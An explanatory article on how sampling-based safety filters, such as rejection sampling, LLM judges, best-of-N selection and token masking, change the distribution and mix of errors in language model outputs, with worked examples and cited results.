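# How safety filters that resample a model's outputs change its error patterns

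## What is a sampling-based safety filter?

A sampling-based safety filter checks each output of a generative model before it reaches a person or another program. When an output fails, the system discards it and keeps drawing new ones from the same model until one passes or it runs out of tries. The filter might reject programs that do not compile, or summaries of a staff interview that give away the employee's phone number. The filter changes the mix of outputs that leave the system, and therefore the mix of errors, without changing the model.

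Drawing again makes sense only because chance affects what a language model writes. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next word. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the chance that the text continues "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the program stops when it draws a special end marker.

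Carrying the multiplication through to the end marker gives a probability for the whole output y:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

These probabilities add up to 1 over all complete outputs, as long as the model always stops eventually. For a given prompt, they form the *base distribution*, which gives the unfiltered model's probability of producing each output.

A sampling-based safety filter needs an *oracle*, a trusted test that sorts outputs into good and bad. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses the TypeScript compiler as the oracle for TypeScript programs. An oracle can be trusted only for the property it tests. The compiler will accept a valid program that solves the wrong problem. Kim and colleagues chose it knowing this, because they wanted to study validity across the whole language rather than success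 on particular tasks.

Oracles are often slow or expensive, and for many purposes the only one available is a person reading the text. A filter is a faster, less expensive substitute. An oracle that is fast enough can itself serve as the filter, blocking every output it classifies as bad. Mathematical proof checkers come close to this ideal. Most filters are less accurate and can both accept bad outputs and reject good ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests miss edge cases in code, while automatic graders for mathematics often recognise only some of the valid answers.

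### Rejection sampling

Drawing a sample, testing it, and discarding it and drawing again if it fails is called rejection sampling, and the technique is much older than language models. Von Neumann (1961), in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, a paper first printed in 1951, describes how to get fair results from a biased coin. The method is to toss the coin twice, reject the pair and start again if the tosses match, and accept the first toss as the result if they differ.

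If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the base distribution over pairs is 0.49 for two heads, 0.09 for two tails, and 0.21 for each of the two mixed pairs. The test passes only the mixed pairs, which are 42% of the total. Among these, heads-first and tails-first are equally likely, at 0.21/0.42 = 0.5 each. Rejecting the matching pairs produces this even distribution without changing the coin.

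The same division works for any model and any filter that gives a fixed verdict on each output. Let the *acceptance rate* α be the probability that one draw from the base distribution passes. The *filtered distribution* Q, the probabilities of the outputs that leave the system, is

Q(y) = P(y)/α if y passes the filter, and Q(y) = 0 otherwise.

The formula comes from adding up the probabilities of each way the system can output y. It may draw y on the first try, with probability P(y), after one rejected draw, with probability (1 − α)P(y), after two, with probability (1 − α)²P(y), and so on. These probabilities sum to P(y)/α. Resampling therefore multiplies the probability of every passing output by 1/α, so passing outputs keep the same odds relative to each other. Bad outputs that the filter misses also become more likely, so removing one kind of error makes the others more common.

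In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) treat this preservation of odds as the method's main strength and the wasted draws as its main weakness. If a fraction α of draws pass, the system needs an average of 1/α draws for each output it releases. They report that fewer than 1% of draws pass in many domains with strict formal rules, so each success takes more than a hundred draws on average. Token masking, which forbids invalid next tokens while the model writes, avoids most of this waste but distorts the distribution of outputs.

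The acceptance rate α varies from prompt to prompt, so its average can be misleading. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 27% of 128 competition mathematics problems per try, on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. A perfect filter would reject nearly every draw on those 44. Any real system therefore limits the number of draws to N, and the probability that it rejects all N for a given prompt is (1 − α)ᴺ.

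### False triggers and misses

A filter *triggers* when it rejects an output. A *false trigger* is the rejection of a good output, and a *miss* is the acceptance of a bad one. Iyengar measured both for a pool of eight language models acting as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A judge picked at random from the pool accepted 93% of the correct answers, which is respectable, and 51% of the wrong ones, which is not. Here is what a filter with those rates would do to 1,000 answers from an imaginary model that is right half the time:

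| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 465 | 35 (false triggers) | 500 |
| Bad outputs | 255 (misses) | 245 | 500 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 720/1,000, or 72%. The *residual error rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are bad, matters most to whoever receives the answers. Here it is 255/720, or about 35%. The filter removed nearly half of the bad answers and lowered the error rate from 50% to about 35%.

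In general, if a share p of the base distribution is good, and the filter accepts good outputs with probability τ and bad ones with probability f, then

α = τp + f(1 − p), and the residual error rate is f(1 − p)/α.

The proportion of bad outputs that slip through, f, is different from the residual error rate, which depends on the model as well as the filter. If the same judges filter a model that is right nine times out of ten, the residual error rate falls to about 6%, even though the judges still miss 51% of the wrong answers.

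The share of wrong outputs that pass a filter and the share of passing outputs that are wrong can move in opposite directions. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with a small number of tests, and a later version, HumanEval+, has many more. Iyengar used the HumanEval tests as the filter and the HumanEval+ tests to judge which programs were wrong, and found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the filter, against 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a far weaker model. But Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that a program that passed the HumanEval tests was more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. The findings are compatible because a weak model's mistakes are easier to catch, but there are far more of them.

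False triggers and misses also do different kinds of damage. A false trigger wastes a draw, and if the system can draw again, it may lose nothing else. If it can't, it loses a good output. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for AI agents to repair. With one attempt per fault, filtering the repairs through a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs that could not be replaced.

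For a fixed prompt and filter, an accepted output is exactly as likely to be wrong on the fortieth draw as on the first, so drawing more samples does not help with misses. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that an imperfect filter limits accuracy no matter how many times the system resamples. Extra draws only make the system more likely to return an answer.

### Sound and complete filters

Kim and colleagues work with *prefix filters*, which check an output while the model is still writing it and can stop it early. They call a filter *sound* if it triggers only on beginnings that no continuation could rescue. One of their filters checks for `torch.aten.softmax`, an operator that does not exist in MLIR, the programming language the model is writing in. No program that uses this operator can compile, so stopping there never discards a valid program. In a language where `list.print` is invalid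 but `list.printAll` is valid, a filter that triggers as soon as `list.print` appears is unsound, because it also stops programs that would have continued with `All`.

A *complete* filter rejects everything that is certain to be bad. If it also checks the finished output, which no continuation can fix, it lets nothing bad through. Kim and colleagues do not require this of their filters, each of which targets a few mistakes that a particular model makes often.

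They ask for only a weakened form of soundness, because strict soundness is often impossible to establish and leads to very complicated filters. A filter has *distributional soundness* within a limit ε if the total probability of its false triggers is below ε under a stated distribution of outputs. Kim and colleagues set ε at 1% and estimated the probability of false triggers from samples. This probability is a share of all draws, good and bad, so the 35 false triggers per 1,000 draws in the table above would be 3.5% and fail the test.

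One filter that passed rejects any TypeScript program that begins with blank space. TypeScript allows blank space there, so the filter is technically unsound. Programs that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, begins this way almost never compile, so the filter rejects very few valid programs from that model. But it rejects many valid programs from Gemma3-12B, which often begins them with a line break.

Soundness limits how often a filter rejects good outputs. It does not limit the residual error rate, as a safety guarantee would, so the word "sound" may mislead readers concerned with safety. For example, a filter that accepts everything is sound because it never rejects a good output, but it leaves the model's error rate unchanged. In the table, a sound filter would have a zero in place of the 35, while the 255 could be any number up to 500.

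The confusion is hard to avoid because neighbouring fields use "sound" in both senses. The coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University use the same convention as Kim and colleagues: a sound tool raises no false alarms, and a complete one overlooks no violations. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) describes a branch of program analysis in which a sound analysis overlooks no bugs, which is nearly the reverse. Smaragdakis's lecture slides, *From Soundiness to Soundness*, offer the best way to resolve this. A tool is sound if its claims are true, so what soundness means depends on the claim. Soundness rules out false alarms if the claim is "this is a bug", and misses if the claim is "there are no bugs here". Kim and colleagues' filters make the first kind of claim, that an output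 is bad.

### Filters in use

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. Kim and colleagues wrote a detector for summaries of conversations between employees and a human resources department. It checks each summary for the exact values of protected fields such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. They used it as their oracle, but an operator who holds the protected values could also run it as a filter. It would miss a leak that worded a protected value differently.

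A compiler is a ready-made filter. The MLIR compiler, for example, rejects invalid programs and reports what went wrong, which helps sort the failures by cause.

No compiler can check ordinary language for harm, so developers train classifiers instead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that classifies completed responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) classifies user prompts and adds a policy category and a confidence score to its verdict, so an application can block clear cases and send doubtful ones to a human reviewer.

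Classifiers can work as prefix filters too. A second version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as the model writes it, while *SentGuard* (2026) runs its check at the end of each sentence and releases only text that it has checked. Kim and colleagues use much simpler prefix filters, which are short Python functions that mostly look for telltale strings.

None of these tests draws a new output by itself. With Qwen3Guard, for instance, the surrounding software controls whether a conversation is interrupted. A classifier becomes part of a sampling-based filter only when the software around it draws another output after a rejection.

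### The term in robotics

Engineers who build controllers for vehicles and robots use "sampling-based safety filter" for a different device. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) proposes a version in which an ordinary controller suggests an action, such as a change of speed. The filter predicts where that action would put the vehicle and samples many possible sequences of further actions from there. If at least one sequence avoids a collision, the controller's action goes ahead. If none does, the filter overrides the controller with a stored backup, typically braking. The samples are possible futures rather than candidate outputs, and the guarantees take a different form. But the two devices share the problem that intervening changes what the system encounters next. After an override, the vehicle is in a position its controller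 would not have put it in, and the controller has to continue from there.

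## Why does removing one kind of error make the others more common?

The filter replaces a rejected output with another draw from the same model, which still has the same faults. Suppose that for some prompt, 1,000 draws contain 600 good outputs, 300 with error A, 80 with error B and 20 with error C. A filter that catches every A and nothing else accepts the other 700. The acceptance rate α is 0.7, so each output that passes becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as likely as before.

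| | Share of outputs, before | Share of outputs, after | Share of errors, before | Share of errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 85.7% | | |
| Error A | 30% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Error B | 8% | 11.4% | 20% | 80% |
| Error C | 2% | 2.9% | 5% | 20% |

Each draw is as likely to contain error B as before, but the system now makes about 1,429 draws for every 1,000 outputs it releases, so those outputs contain about 114 Bs instead of 80. The overall error rate still falls from 40% to 14.3%, so the filter is worth having. The mix of errors changes more than the rate does. Someone who labels 40 bad outputs would expect to find two Cs before filtering and eight after, so an error that was easy to overlook becomes noticeable. Kim and colleagues learned their filters over several rounds for this reason, and in one case a compiler error more than doubled after the filters had almost eliminated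 another.

Real filters are rarely this tidy, and usually catch some of each error. If a filter accepts a share f_B of the outputs with error B, then

Q(B) = P(B) × f_B/α.

Error B becomes more common whenever f_B is larger than α, meaning the filter accepts outputs with error B at a higher rate than outputs overall. Suppose the filter above also catches a fifth of the outputs with error B. It then accepts 684 outputs, and 64 of those have error B. The rate of error B therefore rises from 8% to 9.4%, even though the filter catches some of these errors.

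### How much an error can grow

If a filter has no false triggers, the acceptance rate can't fall below v, the share of good outputs in the base distribution, so no error can become more than 1/v times as common. If 95% of the model's outputs for a prompt are good, 1/v is about 1.05, so an error that made up 2% of outputs can rise to at most about 2.1%.

The cap is much looser when the model is less reliable. The remaining errors can become at most about 1.7 times as common at 60% reliability, but up to 50 times as common at 2%.

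False triggers raise the cap to 1/(τv), where τ is the share of good outputs that the filter accepts. If a model produces 950 good outputs and 50 Bs, a filter that rejects half of the good ones and none of the Bs releases 475 good outputs for every 50 Bs. The error rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. A false trigger therefore wastes a draw and can also replace a good output with a worse one.

### Why averages over prompts mislead

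The cap applies to one prompt at a time. If a deployed system retries each prompt until an output passes, putting the average error rate and average acceptance rate across all its prompts into the same formula can give a badly wrong result.

For example, a model might receive two prompts equally often. Its outputs are 95% good and 5% B on the easy prompt, and 2% good, 90% A and 8% B on the hard one. Across both prompts, B makes up 6.5% of outputs, and a filter that catches every A accepts 55% of draws. The pooled formula predicts that B will rise to 6.5/0.55, or 11.8%.

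B actually makes up 42.5% of the released outputs. On the easy prompt, the filter never triggers, so B stays at 5%. On the hard prompt, the filter accepts only 10% of draws, and 80% of those are Bs. Each prompt accounts for half of the released outputs, so B's overall share is the average of 5% and 80%.

The pooled formula would be right if each rejection sent the system to a new, randomly chosen prompt. The hard prompt would then supply only one in eleven of the accepted outputs, but retrying the same prompt raises its share to one in two. Let b(x) be the base probability of B on prompt x, and α(x) the acceptance rate there. The filtered share of B is the average of b(x)/α(x), while the pooled formula divides the average of b(x) by the average of α(x). The two results differ greatly when an error is concentrated on prompts where few draws pass. The cap fails in the same way when applied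 to averages. The average reliability here is 48.5%, which would imply that no error can much more than double, but B grew 6.5 times.

Limiting the number of draws reduces the effect, because the system then gives up on some of the hard prompts:

| Maximum draws per prompt | Hard prompts that get an output | Share of released outputs with error B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 26.8% |
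| 10 | 65% | 34.6% |
| 20 | 88% | 40.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 42.5% |

Stroebl and colleagues found the same rise in real data. They drew 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, and the share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests grew as they allowed more draws. Each draw is independent of the last, so the rise comes from which problems are left. Most problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The easy ones drop out after a few draws, and on the hard ones a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference they could not explain. They also calculated that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is five draws or fewer for all four models they compared, even when the draws themselves carry no penalty.

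A smaller experiment gave mixed results. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) used public tests as the filter and a separate set of final tests to judge whether answers were correct. For a model named Ornith, the share of wrong answers among those that passed the filter rose from 17 of 54 on the first try to 8 of 15 on a retry. For Gemma, the share did not rise (9 of 49 on the first try and 2 of 13 on a retry). The counts are small, and the retries include both new samples and attempts to repair the failed answer.

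Misses on hard problems can even help. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares retrying each problem until an output passes with dropping the problem and moving on. At intermediate budgets, a filter with some misses increased the number of problems that the retrying system correctly solved, because each miss let it move on from a hard problem sooner.

### The precision ceiling

Running the filter again on the released outputs won't find the remaining errors if the filter gives a fixed verdict on each output, because every released output has already passed and will pass again. The rejection rate will be zero whether 1% of the released outputs are bad or 80%. Finding the remaining errors requires the oracle or a different filter.

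Drawing more samples does not help with them either. Iyengar gives an exact formula for how often a system with N draws releases a good output for a given prompt. Let a be the probability that one draw is both good and accepted, which is τv. Then

S_N = (a/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ᴺ).

The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of the N draws passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/α is the share of accepted outputs that are good, or 1 minus the residual error rate. Iyengar writes s for the acceptance rate and calls a/s the *precision ceiling*. The formula holds whether the system releases the first output that passes or picks one at random from all that pass.

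With the judges from the previous section's table, α is 0.72 and a is 0.465, so the ceiling is 64.6%. One draw gives a good output 46.5% of the time, two draws 59.5% and three draws 63.2%. Further draws can add at most 1.4 percentage points.

When a filter misses fewer bad outputs, the ceiling on its success rate can take more draws to become visible. Iyengar proves that misses lower the success rate by at most N times f, where N is the number of draws and f is the probability that a bad output passes, so a good filter looks nearly perfect when N is small. Forecasts that extend the early part of the success-rate curve are then too high. In his simulations, a standard power-law curve fitted to 32 samples per problem was off by 7.6 percentage points on average when extended to as many as 8,192 draws, while his own formula was off by 1.9.

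The ceiling is more serious for an agent that works in steps, since each step builds on the last. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a chain of n steps in which the agent retries each step until a check passes. If each accepted step is wrong with probability q, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With the opening example's residual error rate of 14.3%, a ten-step chain fails 79% of the time.

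### Judges that share blind spots

A language model acting as a judge may give different verdicts on the same output, and an operator can also consult several judges. Extra checks can raise the limit on how much filtering improves the outputs, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose that half of 1,000 outputs are wrong and that the judges accept every good one. Every judge also accepts the same 150 wrong outputs, and each independently accepts 30% of the other 350. One judge therefore misses 255 wrong outputs. If the system releases only outputs that all its judges accept, two judges miss about 182 and three miss about 159. If each judge still missed 255 but their mistakes were fully independent, three judges would miss only about 66. Adding more judges can't reduce the number missed below 150, and those 150 make up a growing share of what is accepted. They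 are 15% of the original outputs, 20% of what one judge accepts, and 23% of what a large panel accepts.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the general case by giving each wrong output its own probability of passing a check. Wrong outputs that almost always pass limit how much checking can reduce errors. An operator has to test the check on the model's own mistakes, because a judge that is excellent at spotting other people's errors can still accept the ones this model tends to make.

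In practice, judges share many mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99%.

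Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.6. Items that are hard for every judge account for only 7% to 14% of the lost accuracy, depending on how finely Kohli sorts the items by difficulty.

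Judges may make the same errors partly because they read the same grading rules. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which three language models judged 84 cases that a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected number of about 121. The paper suggests that the wording of a grading rule can point so clearly to one answer that every judge gives it, even when the human label differs.

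Operators often take a majority vote instead of requiring every judge to agree, and this can make matters worse. Let T₁ and F₁ be the probabilities that one vote accepts a good and a wrong output, and T_k and F_k the same probabilities for the majority of k votes. Iyengar proves that for a given task, k votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁.

Voting hurts if it increases the acceptance of wrong outputs by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones. He gives an example in which 40% of outputs are good. The judges always accept 90% of the good outputs and never accept the rest, so voting doesn't change how many good outputs are accepted. Of the wrong outputs, 60% fool a judge three times out of four, and the others fool a judge one time in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong outputs on average. The majority of a very large number of judges accepts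 60% of them, since it accepts any output that fools a judge more than half the time. The ceiling on the share of accepted outputs that are good therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

Real judges sometimes meet the condition. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. This lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra votes were wasteful rather than harmful. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 draws. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10 points, which was too high because it ignored how the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

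### Choosing the top-scoring output

Many systems draw N outputs, score each one and release the one with the highest score, without requiring a minimum score. Engineers call this method best-of-N. The scores often come from a reward model, which is trained to rate outputs.

Best-of-N changes the odds of the surviving outputs relative to each other. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes each output by its rank u, the share of the model's outputs for that prompt that score lower. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output by N × uᴺ⁻¹. When N is 64, an output in the middle of the ranking is almost never selected, and one at the very top becomes 64 times as likely. Half of the time, the selected output comes from roughly the top 1% of the ranking.

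The cap of 1/v therefore no longer holds. If a model is 99.9% reliable but its rare bad outputs score higher than anything else it writes, 64 draws will include at least one bad output 6.2% of the time, and best-of-N will always return one when they do. This makes the error 62 times as common, whereas accept-or-reject filtering without false triggers could make it at most 0.1% more common. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, best-of-N can only return outputs that the base model already produces, so the danger from a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

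Iyengar shows that, as N grows, the success rate approaches a different ceiling, the share of good outputs at the top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than a/α. On MATH-500, selecting by a score that combines several weaker verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, selecting by the same score was right about 43% of the time, worse than querying a single judge once.

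Whether more draws help depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues model a score as true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that a top score remains good evidence of quality, and best-of-N keeps improving with more draws. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are more common, the top scores eventually reflect error rather than quality, and the selected output is no better than a random draw. It can be worse than random if the scorer's errors vary most on the worst outputs.

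Such failures appear to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the outputs ranked in the top eighth were less accurate than average, and all six involved the same set of programming problems. On those problems, the program that the reward model InternLM2-7B ranked highest out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a single draw.

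A scorer's overall accuracy can hide problems like this, because best-of-N only compares outputs for the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates, the best with a quality of 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. A judge can produce ties like this on every prompt and still agree well with human ratings overall, if its scores separate easy prompts from hard ones.

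Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *ROC-n-reroll* that accept-or-reject sampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same amount of computation, and that both converge to the same accuracy as computation increases. This fits with Iyengar's results if the pass mark rises with the budget, since a strict enough pass mark accepts only the top-scoring outputs. *ROC-n-reroll* also shows that results at small budgets generally can't predict results at large ones. Gui and colleagues' analysis explains why for best-of-N. A system with N draws depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of the ranking, so a trial with 32 draws per prompt gives very little information about an error that occupies the top thousandth.

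## Does it matter whether the filter resamples, masks tokens or refuses?

All three methods can block the same outputs, but each replaces them with something different. Refusal returns an error message or an apology, and resampling returns another draw from the same model. Token masking acts while the model is still writing, so the output keeps its beginning but is forced to end differently.

The table shows 1,000 requests in the first example from the previous section, where the filter blocks all outputs with error A and no others.

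| | Good | Error A | Error B | Error C | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 600 | 300 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Refusal | 600 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 300 |
| Resampling | 857 | 0 | 114 | 29 | 0 |
| Token masking | 600 to 900 | 0 | 80 to 380 | 20 to 320 | 0 |

Refusal leaves the number of Bs at 80, but their share of the answers rises from 8% to 11.4% because only 700 answers remain. Resampling produces the same share. An answer therefore deserves the same trust under either system, but resampling releases 43 more harmful outputs.

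Resampling also releases 257 more good outputs than refusal does, or six for each extra bad one. Assuming a refusal does neither good nor harm, resampling is the better choice here if a bad output does less than six times as much harm as a good one does good. But on the previous section's hard prompt, 2% of draws are good and 8% have error B, so resampling replaces refusals with four outputs with error B for every good one. Across the easy and hard prompts together, B would have occurred in 6.5% of requests with refusal, instead of 42.5% with resampling. Limiting the number of draws is a compromise between resampling and refusal, since the system refuses once it reaches the limit.

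### Why masking distorts the distribution

At each step, masking software works out which next tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table gives only ranges for masking because the result depends on how the blocked outputs begin.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five-bit strings. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model is equally likely to choose 0 or 1 for each bit, so every string has probability 1/32. Resampling accepts 17/32 of the draws and gives each valid string probability 1/17, or about 6%.

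Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. The mask allows either value for the first bit, so half of the outputs start with 0. After a first 0, it allows only zeros, so all of those outputs become 00000. The 16 strings that start with 1 stay at 1/32 each. All 15 invalid strings start with 0, so masking moves their entire probability to 00000, while resampling spreads it across all 17 valid strings.

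This matters for safety if 00000 is a bad output that the grammar can't detect. Resampling makes it less than twice as common, in line with the cap of 1/v from the previous section. Masking makes it 16 times as common, and that factor has no general limit. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example in which a model writes two letters, each A or B, and only AA is forbidden. Half of the outputs start with A, and masking turns all of them into AB. If the model would write B after A only once in 10,000 times, masking makes AB 10,000 times as common.

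Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If mₜ is the total probability that the model places on allowed tokens at step t, masking produces a valid output y with probability

P(y)/(m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ).

For 00000, m is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so its probability under masking is (1/32)/(1/16) = 1/2. Resampling divides the probability of every passing output by the same α, whereas masking divides by a number that depends on the output.

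In absolute terms, though, masking can add at most 1 − α to the probability of any error. Masking is equivalent to letting the model write freely and, whenever it picks a forbidden token, redrawing only that token. With probability α, no token needs redrawing and the output is what the model would have written anyway. In the table, the limit is 30 percentage points, or 300 outputs in 1,000. The bit strings reach their limit, since 00000 gains 15/32.

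The distortion arises because a mask checks whether a prefix can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely it is to do so. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the missing quantity, expected future grammaticality, as the probability that the model will continue a prefix to a valid output. For the bit strings, this probability is 1/16 after a first bit of 0 and 1 after a first bit of 1. Multiplying each first bit's probability of 1/2 by these values gives odds of 1 to 16 for a first bit of 0, and so the correct probability of 1/17 for 00000. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, show that the distortion at each step depends on how much this probability varies among the allowed tokens. If it is the same for all of them, masking causes no distortion at that step.

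Calculating the probability exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for real text. Plain resampling avoids the calculation but can be very slow. Melcer and colleagues point out that if each token has a small, constant chance of error, the acceptance rate falls exponentially with length. At a 1% chance per token, a 200-token text takes about seven draws on average, and a 1,000-token text takes about 23,000.

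### Resampling that remembers its failures

Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), which Parys and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the same distribution as plain resampling with fewer wasted draws. Like masking, it checks whether a prefix can still lead to a valid output.

CARS first samples an output without a mask. Whether or not that output is valid, CARS then records every next token that the grammar would have forbidden at each position. It stores these forbidden continuations in a trie, a tree in which outputs with the same beginning share a branch.

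For each prefix u, the system tracks pᵤ, the probability that a continuation of u avoids all the recorded dead ends. This is 0 at a dead end and 1 for a prefix that leads to no recorded dead end. For the prefixes in between, it is the average over the possible next tokens a, weighted by their probabilities:

pᵤ = Σₐ P(a | u) × pᵤₐ.

On later draws, the system picks token a after prefix u with probability P(a | u) × pᵤₐ/pᵤ.

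Suppose the first draw from the five-bit model is 01101. The system discards it and records 01 as a dead end. The value for the prefix 0 falls to 1/2, and the value for the empty prefix (before any bit is drawn) falls to 3/4. The probability that the next draw starts with 0 is therefore (1/2 × 1/2)/(3/4), or 1/3. If that draw is 00000, the system releases it and records 001, 0001 and 00001 as dead ends too. The value for the prefix 0 is now 1/16. Every later draw is valid, and each has a 1/17 chance of being 00000.

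Parys and colleagues prove that the released outputs follow the exact conditional distribution from the first draw onwards, even while the trie is incomplete. In the example above, the trie rules out eight strings after the first draw and leaves 24, each with probability 1/24. The final check rejects the seven invalid strings among them, so the 17 valid strings remain equally likely. The general proof likewise relies on the trie never ruling out the beginning of a valid output. The probability of drawing each valid output is therefore its base probability divided by the same number, the value for the empty prefix. That value never rises as the trie grows, so the acceptance rate never falls.

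A second theorem concerns diminishing returns. On average, each draw removes no more probability from future draws than the one before it. The proof takes any two outputs and compares the two orders in which they could arrive. Let r and s be the probabilities that only the first or only the second output would remove, and c the probability that either would remove. Averaged over both orders, the advantage of the earlier draw is proportional to

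(r − s)² + c(2 − r − s − 2c),

which is never negative, because r + c and s + c are each at most 1. An operator can therefore stop updating the trie once several draws in a row have removed very little. The outputs remain exact.

CARS makes resampling less wasteful, but errors that the grammar can't detect still become 1/α times as common, where α is the fraction of the original model's outputs that the grammar accepts. Kim and colleagues also use CARS with their learned filters.

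CARS can need far fewer draws than plain resampling. In a test with XML files, it produced 100 valid files in 440 draws, while plain resampling failed to produce 100 in 2,000. Masking's distortion can also make outputs less accurate. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1,034 questions by writing queries in SQL, a database language, under the same grammar with each method. With masking, 52.5% of the queries returned the right result, compared with 57.6% with plain resampling and 57.8% with CARS. Plain resampling took about two draws per question and CARS took 1.11, so avoiding the distortion required little extra sampling.

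The trie applies to a single prompt, so CARS is most useful when an operator wants many outputs from that prompt. It works badly when invalid outputs have little in common at the start. If the rule is that a certain word must appear in 20th place, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of beginnings. CARS can rule out even less with a safety classifier that judges only finished texts, because the classifier can't identify where an output became unacceptable.

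### Correcting the mask

Özgü and colleagues keep the mask and add a small model that predicts how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid output. Their method, SHIM, multiplies the token's probability by that prediction. To train the small model, they drew 1,000 outputs for each grammar from the unmasked language model and labelled every token by whether the finished output was valid. The small model's inputs are the candidate token and the current state of the software that tracks the grammar, which the mask has already computed.

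The tests of SHIM used 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits, with Mistral-7B as the language model. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each method's outputs and the correct conditional distribution, which is zero when the two distributions match. ASAp, an older method, also learns from dead ends, but it draws its samples through a mask, so its early outputs are biased. The table shows averages over the 14 grammars.

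| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression is even faster than masking, probably because it steers the model away from beginnings that force long endings. It had lower divergence than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. ASAp's result comes from only 100 samples per grammar, which may be too few for it to converge.

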